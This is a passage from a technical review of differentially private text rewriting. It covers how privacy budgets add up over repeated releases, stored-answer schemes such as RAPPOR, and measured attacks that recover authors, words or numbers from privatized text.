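Post-processing explains both results. Reconstruction cannot add information about the author, so it cannot help an attacker who already makes full use of the private text. The static attacker was trained on clean emails and did badly on garbled ones until the language model turned them back into text the attacker could classify. Anyone who has the garbled text can do the same, so testing with only a static attacker makes the private text look safer than it is.

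An owner who releases only the reconstruction may still gain some protection. On Yelp reviews rewritten at the noisiest setting of a system that adds noise to word vectors, GPT-4o mini's reconstruction lowered the adaptive attacker's F1 from 73.5 to 25.6. So few correct words were left that the model wrote a coherent text around the wrong ones. The reconstructions also became harder to match to their originals at such settings, while those for 1-Diffractor became easier.

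The study also reports that reconstruction makes the mental health posts less useful for training a classifier, with F1 falling from 63.4 to 53.5 in several settings. Neither figure varied across three training runs, and they correspond to 45 and 38 correct answers out of 71. The classifier probably gave every post the same label both times, so the drop may come from a different set of test posts rather than worse text.

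### Sending one stored version

The simplest way to repeat a release is to rewrite the text once, keep the result and send everyone the same copy. In the earlier example of four recipients who pool their copies of a letter, fresh rewrites at ε = 2 each give a total of 8, while identical copies of one rewrite give a total of 2, however many are sent.

The drawback of identical copies is that two recipients who compare them can see they come from the same writer. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) dealt with this problem in a system that Google used to collect statistics on Chrome settings from users who had opted in. It starts from the coin-flipping survey, which has ε = ln 3 per answer. If the same person answers 100 times, flipping new coins each time, and 75 of the answers are "yes", an observer who began at even odds now has odds of 3⁵⁰ (about 7 × 10²³) to 1 that the truth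 is "yes".

RAPPOR therefore randomises in two stages. The user's device randomises the true answer once and stores the result, called the permanent response. For every report, the device randomises the stored answer afresh, without using the true answer again. The fresh noise makes it harder to track a user by their stored answer. An observer with enough reports will learn the stored answer, but that answer is itself differentially private.

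*Randomized Response with Gradual Release of Privacy Budget* gives the exact total for K reports on one yes/no fact, where ε_s is the budget of the stored answer and ε_r that of each report:

$$\varepsilon_K=\ln\frac{e^{\varepsilon_s+K\varepsilon_r}+1}{e^{\varepsilon_s}+e^{K\varepsilon_r}}.$$

With both budgets at 1, the total budget is 0.43 for one report, 0.74 for two and 0.9997 for nine, compared with 9 for the nine independent answers to the Boilerjuice question. A majority vote over the nine reports still matches the stored answer 93.5% of the time. But the stored answer is true only 73.1% of the time, so the vote matches the truth 70.1% of the time.

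A text owner could copy this design by storing one private rewrite and sending each recipient a different paraphrase of it. The paraphrases are post-processing, so the total privacy budget stays at that of the stored version. They would only partly hide their common source, because they would all repeat its mistakes. If the stored version of the Boilerjuice review reads "ate from The", every faithful paraphrase will be about eating.

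### When the text changes between releases

Storing an answer works only while the true value stays the same. Erlingsson and colleagues warn that the protection weakens when a user's successive values are related, as in the extreme case of reporting one's age in days every day. Each new value needs a new stored answer, and a long run of related answers can reveal the value.

*Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* (Ding, Kulkarni and Yekhanin, 2017) addresses this problem for figures that change every day, such as the number of seconds a person spends in an app. In this scheme, which Microsoft deployed on millions of Windows devices, each device stores in advance a one-bit answer for each of a few levels. It then rounds each day's figure to one of these levels and sends the stored bit. Each device uses a random threshold to round up or down, so the errors cancel out across users. Small changes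 in the figure usually don't change the level, so the device sends the same bit again. A user whose figures are rounded to w different levels has a total privacy budget of wε.

Data on 3 million users over 31 days suggest that w is usually small. For each of the two apps in the study, more than 2 million people had the same pattern, a single unchanging level. Between 1% and 5% had a pattern shared with at most one other user.

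Ding and colleagues state that storing answers violates differential privacy in the strict sense. When a stored answer changes, the collector knows for certain that the value has changed, but not what the old or new value is. To address this, they flip each reported bit with a small probability, which makes it harder to tell when the value changed.

*Frequency Estimation of Evolving Data Under Local Differential Privacy* (Arcolezi, Pinzón and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. A user's values over nine days are 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 2, 1, 1, 3, and the stored answers for 1, 2 and 3 happen to be 2, 2 and 3. The server receives 2, 2, 2, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3. It cannot determine the values, but it can detect that days four and nine differ from the rest. The change on day six stays hidden only because 1 and 2 have the same stored answer.

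They also prove that no scheme can avoid the problem indefinitely. If every new report must reveal information about the current value, so that none meets a budget of α by itself, the whole series exceeds a total budget of ε after ε/α reports. With α = 0.1, a total budget of 1 covers fewer than ten reports.

An edited letter raises the same difficulty. Suppose the owner's program resends the stored rewrite if the letter is unchanged and makes a new one if the owner has edited it. The total privacy budget for the contents of the two drafts is then 2ε. The edit itself is not protected, because a recipient who gets two different versions knows that the owner edited the letter. An unedited letter has zero probability of producing two different versions, so no finite ε covers the edit.

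To hide the edit, the program has to behave the same way whether or not there was one. It could keep sending the old version, but then the correction would never reach the reader. It could also make fresh rewrites on fixed dates. If a letter goes out every week for a year and is rewritten once a month, the total is 12ε instead of the 52ε for weekly rewrites, but a correction could wait up to a month. Rounding, which protects the telemetry scheme against small changes, has no obvious counterpart for text. A program would need a rule for when two drafts count as the same, and it would have to read both drafts to apply the rule.

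### A noisier version first, a sharper one later

The reviewer's earlier move from ε = 1 to ε = 3, which had a total of 3 instead of 4, followed a rule from *Randomized Response with Gradual Release of Privacy Budget*. Mingen Pan, its author, set two requirements for moving from a budget ε₁ to a larger ε₂. The new answer must be exactly as reliable as a single answer at ε₂, and the two answers together must be ε₂-differentially private. Solving for these gives the probability that a true first answer stays true and the probability that a false one stays false:

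$$p_{\text{true}}=\frac{e^{\varepsilon_2}-e^{-\varepsilon_1}}{e^{\varepsilon_2}-e^{-\varepsilon_2}},\qquad p_{\text{false}}=\frac{e^{\varepsilon_1+\varepsilon_2}-1}{e^{2\varepsilon_2}-1}.$$

When ε rises from 1 to 2, the reviewer keeps a true answer 96.8% of the time and corrects a false one 64.4% of the time. The new answer is then true with probability 0.731 × 0.968 + 0.269 × 0.644 = 88.1%, the same as a single answer at ε = 2. The table shows what an observer can conclude from both answers.

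| First answer | Second answer | Probability if the truth is yes | Probability if the truth is no | Odds for yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 70.8% | 9.6% | 7.39 to 1 |
| no | yes | 17.3% | 2.3% | 7.39 to 1 |
| yes | no | 2.3% | 17.3% | 1 to 7.39 |
| no | no | 9.6% | 70.8% | 1 to 7.39 |

The odds depend only on the second answer and change by a factor of 7.39, or e², so the true total for the pair is 2. Adding up the budgets step by step would overstate it. When the answers differ, the update alone can change the odds by a factor of e³, so the basic theorem would give 1 + 3 = 4.

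The reviewer can repeat the update any number of times, keeping only the latest answer, and the total privacy budget always equals the latest budget. Pan also gives formulas for questions with more than two options. In a simulation with 1,000 yes/no values and ten updates, the estimated share of "yes" was as accurate as theory predicts for single answers, and more accurate than with RAPPOR's repeated noisy reports. The method requires that the budget only increase and that the true answer stay the same.

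Pan's applications are RAPPOR, estimates of averages, and markets in which people sell private data at several levels of accuracy. None involves generated text. As published, DP-BART, DP-Prompt and DP-MLM all draw fresh randomness on each run.

The linked noise of Andersson and colleagues would change that for DP-BART. Suppose the owner has released a rewrite and wants one with half the noise. The program keeps a quarter of the old noise and adds fresh noise with 0.87 times the new standard deviation. The result has the right amount of noise, and the old vector is equivalent to the new one with more noise added. Under zCDP, if the first rewrite uses one unit of ρ, the less noisy one uses four, and the pair uses four instead of five.

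Token-by-token systems offer no such shortcut, because the noisier draw is not a blurred version of the sharper one. With two possible tokens, randomly changing the sharper choice by a fixed rule turns its probability p into ap + b, for some constants a and b. Doubling the temperature leaves 50% unchanged but turns 90% into 75% and 99% into 91%, and no straight line passes through those three points.

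### Conversations that repeat the same facts

A chat program usually sends the earlier messages again with each new one, and an agent may pass the same facts to several services. Reusing a stored private version handles exact repeats. Requests for something new that depends on old facts are harder to handle.

*Dependency-Aware Privacy for Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Anshumaan, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) proposes RootGuard, a system for agents that handle numbers such as laboratory values. At the start of a conversation, RootGuard adds noise to each basic value once and stores the results. If a service later asks for the body mass index, the agent computes it from the stored height and weight. Every answer is then post-processing of the noisy values, whatever the service asks and however often.

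Adding independent noise to derived values can leak much more than the stated budget would allow. For example, a service might ask for 1/x, where x is between 1 and 100. Near x = 1, a small change in x moves 1/x across much of its range, so noise that would hide the change in x does not hide it in 1/x. Anshumaan and colleagues show that the effective ε can be about 100 times the stated one in this case.

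They tested the system on eight medical scores, such as one for liver scarring that combines age, a platelet count and two enzyme levels, with 200 patients for each score from a US health survey. The simulated service requested every input twice before the final calculation. At ε = 0.1 and the same stated total budget, the average error in the score was 20.3% with fresh noise on each request. Reusing stored noisy values cut the error to 11.4%, and giving more of the budget to the inputs that matter most for the score cut it to 7.8%.

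The comparison somewhat favours storage because the service in the fresh-noise version used only the latest copy of each input. Averaging all its copies would have narrowed the gap, but the earlier calculations on split budgets suggest that the service would still have done worse than a single release with the whole budget.

In a second experiment, an attacker combined the copies to estimate the true inputs. With fresh noise, the attacker's error fell from 10.2% after one request to 3.2% after sixteen. With stored values, it stayed at 13.2% for equal budgets and 11.9% for weighted ones. The score results also held in 21,600 sessions with a real agent running on GPT-5.4 nano, where the scores had errors of 7.6% with RootGuard and 22.2% with fresh noise.

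The ε of 0.1 is a metric-privacy figure, so it gives much weaker protection than the same ε in standard differential privacy. The system divides each value's range into 1,000 steps and counts ε per step. Its output can therefore change the odds between two values by a factor of e if they are 1% of the range apart, and by a factor of about e¹⁰⁰ if they are at opposite ends. The system hides the exact reading but not whether it is normal or dangerously high.

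For text, the same principle means that a summary, a translation and a reply should all start from the stored private letter. This is easy while the letter is the only source. It is harder when the user types a new message that mentions the supplier again, because the program must recognise the name and use its stored replacement. Anshumaan and colleagues assume that the program detects every sensitive item, but the tagger in the DP-Fusion tests missed some, and each miss in a conversation would expose the item itself.

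*PLANTWIN* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) limits repeated disclosure without adding noise. A program on the user's machine describes files to a remote planning model using only a fixed vocabulary of types, relations and risk levels, and it keeps a running disclosure budget for each file. In 60 tasks, the planner never received a sensitive item, and usefulness fell by less than 2.2%. The disclosure budget is not a differential privacy ε. Because the labels are exact, each new one rules out some possibilities for certain, and the program must stop disclosing information about a file when that file's budget runs out.

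## How much repeated rewriting leaks in practice

Composition theorems give an upper bound on what any observer could learn from a set of rewrites. To measure what a real attacker learns, researchers have to attack the rewrites. These attacks give only a lower bound on the leakage, because a stronger attack might recover more. For text rewriting, the two bounds are far apart, and nearly all published attacks use only one rewrite of each text.

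### Turning a success rate into an ε

As with randomised response, an attacker who has to choose between two equally likely originals is right with probability at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε). An attacker who is right with probability p therefore proves that

$$\varepsilon\ge\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A success rate of 90% shows that ε is at least 2.2, while a success rate of 50% gives a lower bound of 0, which is compatible with any ε.

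The two figures also rest on different assumptions about the attacker. The definition of differential privacy allows for an observer who has already narrowed the original down to two texts. Many real attackers know only what kind of text to expect. *ATTAXONOMY* (2024) classifies attacks by such assumptions and proves separate limits on reconstruction for attackers who know only the data's distribution.

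### One rewrite and two candidates

Li and colleagues compare six rewriting systems using a test they call the Text Distinguishability Audit (TeDA). In each trial, a program draws two texts from a dataset, picks one at random and rewrites it. The attacker gets the rewrite and both original texts and has to identify which one was rewritten. One attacker is a language model, Qwen3-8B, that reads all three texts. The other converts them into vectors and picks the original whose vector is closest to the rewrite's.

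Li and colleagues ran 10,000 trials per setting on flight enquiries, film reviews, voice assistant requests and Trustpilot reviews. To allow for luck, they calculated ε from the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the observed success rate. Even an attacker who is right all 10,000 times therefore shows only that ε is at least 7.54. By the same formula, being right in all of a million trials would raise that bound to about 12.1, and reaching a bound of 20 would take about 2.6 billion trials. No practical test of this kind could show that a system with a nominal ε of 1,000 really leaks that much.

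ADePT and DP-BART, which add noise to a vector, scored close to zero on all four datasets, even at a nominal ε of 2,500. The systems that choose tokens one by one scored much higher at the same nominal ε, as did DP-ST, which replaces subject-verb-object triples.

The token count is part of the reason. For the music request "listen to westbam alumb allergic on google music", a nominal ε of 250 adds up to 2,000 with DP-MLM, which splits the request into 8 words, and to 3,000 with DP-Prompt, which splits it into 12 tokens. The total stays at 250 with DP-BART. But the token count cannot be the whole explanation, because converting the budgets to totals left the ranking unchanged.

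When an attacker compared DP-BART's and ADePT's vectors before and after the noise, the attack's success rose steadily with ε and came close to the maximum possible. The noisy vectors therefore still identify the original text, and the decoder loses most of that information when it turns them into text.

This can happen even when the noise looks overwhelming. At ε = 250, DP-BART's noise is about 2.4 times as long as the vector it hides. But the noise spreads over 3,640 numbers, and only the part along the line between two candidates can mislead an attacker choosing between them. That part is about a sixtieth of the noise's total length. The decoder has a much harder task, because it must produce a whole sentence from all 3,640 noisy numbers.

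A low score can also come from a rewriting system that works badly. DP-BART's score fell when ε rose from 1,000 to 2,500, even though the noise was weaker. Li and colleagues attribute this to the decoder producing memorised text, such as "The following is a rush transcript." The score of DP-Paraphrase, the earlier system of Mattern and colleagues, was flat across all values of ε. At 2,500, it rewrote the music request as "The people are on the internet", because its model was trained on short sentence pairs and is strongly biased towards similar sentences. A better decoder could make DP-BART's texts easier to trace without any change in ε.

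The two text attackers also succeeded on different examples. When DP-MLM turned "flights from indianapolis to seattle washington" into "moving from india to salt washing", only the language model identified the source. The vector comparison was the only one to identify "explain restriction ap 57" from a DP-Prompt rewrite. An attacker who combined both methods would probably do better than with either alone.

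In the main experiments, the wrong candidate was usually very different from the true one, such as "what is bna" in the flight example. The scores therefore mostly show whether the subject of a text survives rewriting. They give little evidence about whether an attacker could tell apart two complaints that differ only in the company's name.

### Recovering the original words

Other attackers have no list of candidates and try to recover the words themselves. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best possible strategy against word-by-word replacement. For a private word y, the attacker picks the original word x that maximises

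$$\Pr[x]\cdot\Pr[y\mid x].$$

The attacker judges each candidate word x by how common it is, estimated from similar texts, and by the chance that the system turns x into y, which anyone who knows the system can calculate. A more elaborate version of the attack also uses a language model to judge how well x fits the surrounding private words.

The simple attack on SanText+, a version of the SanText system, recovered 18% of the sensitive words in film reviews at a per-word budget of ε = 2, 65% at ε = 2.8 and 84% at ε = 3.2. The elaborate attack on CusText+, which chooses each replacement from a list of 20 words, recovered 50.3% at ε = 4. This was 46.4% better than the strongest earlier attack and close to 52.5%, the researchers' estimate of the best possible result.

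The attacker needed only 1,000 sentences similar to the hidden ones. When the attacker's sentences came from a different kind of text, the new attacks did only about as well as older ones.

Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, asked commercial chatbots to restore the original text of 284 short Wikipedia passages about public events. MadLib, a system that adds noise to word vectors under metric DP, had garbled each passage. The table gives the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, counting only details such as names, dates and places that were missing from the private version.

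| ε per word | Passages with at least one detail recovered | Share of missing details recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94.0% | 56.4% |
| 8 | 77.1% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 1.0% |

The paper's headline success rates, in the middle column, are much higher than the share of details recovered. Pang and colleagues also assume that the chatbots had been trained on the passages. A model trained on text about the 2014 Eurovision Song Contest can fill in Copenhagen and the previous year's winning singer, but it has no such training data for a private letter. Against DP-Prompt, the success rate never exceeded 34%, because the paraphrases had kept most of the details and left the attacker little to recover.

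Later work tested text that a model is less likely to have memorised. *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction* used language models to repair privatised reviews, forum posts and emails, and showed that this mainly helps attackers who trained on clean text. *Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) randomises single characters in emails and clinical notes. Language models recovered personal details from the randomised text about as often as random words, and non-sensitive words far more often. This is probably because a model can guess a misspelt common word from its context but not a misspelt surname.

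### More texts by the same author

*With Privacy, Size Matters* tests how the number of texts affects usefulness and privacy. The experiment rewrote each text once with three systems, then trained classifiers on 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the rewritten texts.

Rewritten texts were more useful in larger datasets. On AG News, a collection of 120,000 news articles, a topic classifier trained on DP-BART rewrites at ε = 500 improved from an F1 of 53.0 with a tenth of the data to 57.7 with all of it. On a task of judging whether one sentence implies another, the score rose from 75.9 to 81.6 with 1-Diffractor's noisiest setting and from 87.1 to 89.4 with the original texts.

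Attackers also benefited. In the Yelp test, an adaptive attacker learned from rewritten reviews by 50 authors, then predicted who wrote a new rewritten review. Random guessing would be right about 2% of the time.

| Version of the reviews | F1 with about 44 reviews per author | About 220 per author | About 441 per author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 8.1 | 45.6 | 63.5 |
| 1-Diffractor, ε = 3 per word | 6.6 | 20.8 | 52.8 |
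| DP-Prompt, ε = 1.33 per token | 3.6 | 9.2 | 20.7 |
| DP-BART, ε = 1,500 per review | 7.7 | 12.6 | 21.9 |
| DP-BART, ε = 500 per review | 4.7 | 6.3 | 8.6 |

The guarantee for any single review is the same in all three columns, but the number of private outputs that depend on the same person grows, and their privacy budgets add up under composition. An author with 441 reviews, each rewritten once at ε = 500, has a total ε of about 220,000 against someone who wants to learn a fact that affects them all, such as who wrote them. The attacker in this experiment had to classify one review at a time. Someone who knew that forty anonymous reviews came from one account could combine the guesses for all forty, but the experiment did not measure this.

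Meisenbacher and Matthes, who ran the study, conclude that larger datasets generally improve the trade-off between privacy and usefulness. Their measure, relative gain, compares the attacker's success on rewrites with its success on originals, and success on originals rises quickly with more data. With 1-Diffractor at ε = 3, the gain against the adaptive attacker was best at half the Yelp data and fell afterwards. For an author who wants to stay anonymous, the rise from 6.6 to 52.8 matters more than relative gain.

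The study also reports that each text is better hidden in a larger collection. It ranked all the texts by their similarity to a rewrite and recorded the position of the true original. For DP-Prompt at ε = 1.33 per token, the original's average position on Yelp moved from 59th to 441st as the collection grew tenfold. Relative to the size of the collection, the original was no better hidden, because its average position went from the top 2.7% to the top 2.0%. With 1-Diffractor at ε = 3, the original ranked first at every collection size.

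On a million tweets by 1,000 authors, the attacker identified fewer than 1% of DP-Prompt's rewrites at every size. A sentiment classifier trained on those rewrites reached about 50% accuracy, roughly the share of positive tweets, so the rewriting had removed the sentiment along with the style.

### Several versions of one text

No published experiment seems to give an attacker several private rewrites of one whole text and measure how the attacker's success grows with each. The nearest evidence is a study of numbers, *Fresh Keys, Stale Secrets*, in which Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated small firms that repeatedly ask a cloud language model about the same prices and costs. A program disguises the numbers in each prompt. The model's provider links the prompts and tries to work out the firm's profit margin, succeeding if its guess is within 5 percentage points.

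The disguise Preempt adds metric-DP noise to each number. At ε = 2, the attacker's hit rate rose from 18.9% after one prompt to 51.1% after sixteen, or about two points per extra prompt. At ε = 0.5, it rose by 8.3 points in total. Another disguise replaces numbers through a secret map that keeps their order. Over sixteen prompts, the best attacker gained 30.0 points when each prompt used a fresh map, but only 0.6 points when all prompts used one stored map. Most of these disguises had looked safe for margins when judged by a single prompt.

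Averaging sharpened the repeated star ratings, and *From Mean to Extreme* (2024) shows that it also helps attackers reconstruct data. Averaging T independent noisy copies should divide the attacker's error by the square root of T. In one setting that Anshumaan and colleagues tested, sixteen copies cut the error by a factor of 3.5 instead of the predicted 4.

The formula of Tong and colleagues extends directly to several versions of a text. For each candidate word x, the attacker multiplies Pr[x] by the probability, given x, of each private word seen in that position, just as a majority vote combines several yes/no answers. The table applies this to a word from a list of 20 equally likely words. Each rewrite keeps the true word with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 19) and otherwise picks one of the other 19 at random.

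| Rewrites | Word recovered, with ε = 2 for each rewrite | Word recovered, with a total ε of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 99.9% |
| 2 | 28% | 89% |
| 5 | 46% | 46% |
| 10 | 67% | 24% |

When each rewrite has the same fixed privacy budget, the attacker's best guess starts to improve only with the third version. When the total budget is fixed instead, every split of it across rewrites makes the attacker do worse. Real paraphrases don't line up word by word, so they may not follow either pattern.

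A small change to TeDA could settle the question. The attacker would still choose between two candidates, but would get 1, 2, 5 or 10 independent rewrites of the same text instead of always getting one. Keeping the budget of each rewrite fixed would show how much privacy an owner loses by rewriting again. A second set of tests would keep the total budget fixed, to show whether splitting it across rewrites helps or hinders the attacker.

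Several details would affect the result:

- The single rewrite should give the attacker a success rate of around 60%. If it is already close to the ceiling of 7.54, no growth can show. Ten independent pieces of yes/no evidence, each 60% reliable, would raise the success rate to 73%.
- Some of the wrong candidates should differ from the true one in a single fact, such as the company's name.
- Ten copies of one stored rewrite should serve as a control. The attacker's success should then stay flat.
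- Some sets should mix a paraphrase, a summary and a translation. Zhang and colleagues found for statistics that, at a fixed total, an added release helps reconstruction only if it reveals something about the data that earlier releases did not. Different kinds of rewrite might do that.

The computing time would be moderate. Li and colleagues report that each system completed 10,000 trials in less than an hour on one graphics card. The two halves together need 27 rewrites per trial, so testing one system at one budget would take about a day on each dataset.

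### Two readings of a very large ε

Researchers who publish readable private text usually report budgets in the hundreds or thousands, and there are two ways to interpret such a number.

Read strictly, a document-level guarantee of ε = 250 rules out almost nothing that a text's owner would worry about. Igamberdiev and Habernal use the example of 10^60 possible twenty-word texts. For these, a program satisfies the guarantee even if it prints the original word for word except in about one run in 10^48, when it prints a random other text. DP-Prompt, which copied the Boilerjuice sentence at ε = 250 per token, comes close to being such a program. Adding up budgets of this size over several rewrites gives a larger limit that is just as meaningless.

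On the other reading, ε is a loose upper bound on what leaks from a system that protects well in practice. The near-zero scores of ADePT and DP-BART support this. *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting* (Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes, 2025) supports it too. The paper compares differentially private systems with its own system, PrivFill, which has no privacy guarantee. PrivFill deletes one sentence at a time and has a language model write a replacement from the sentences around it. It kept texts more useful than the differentially private systems did but could not beat them in tests against attackers, so the noise did provide some protection.

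Both readings can be correct, because the first concerns what the theorem guarantees and the second what particular attackers achieved. The measured protection applies only to the system, dataset and attack tested, and it can vanish when one of them changes. DP-BART's text hides its source but its vector reveals it, so the protection depends on a decoder that no proof covers. An owner who relies on that protection also cannot use the composition theorem to estimate how much more a second rewrite leaks. If the theorem's bound for one rewrite is hundreds of times larger than the measured leakage, doubling the bound does not give an estimate of the leakage from two rewrites. Only an attack on both versions can provide that estimate.
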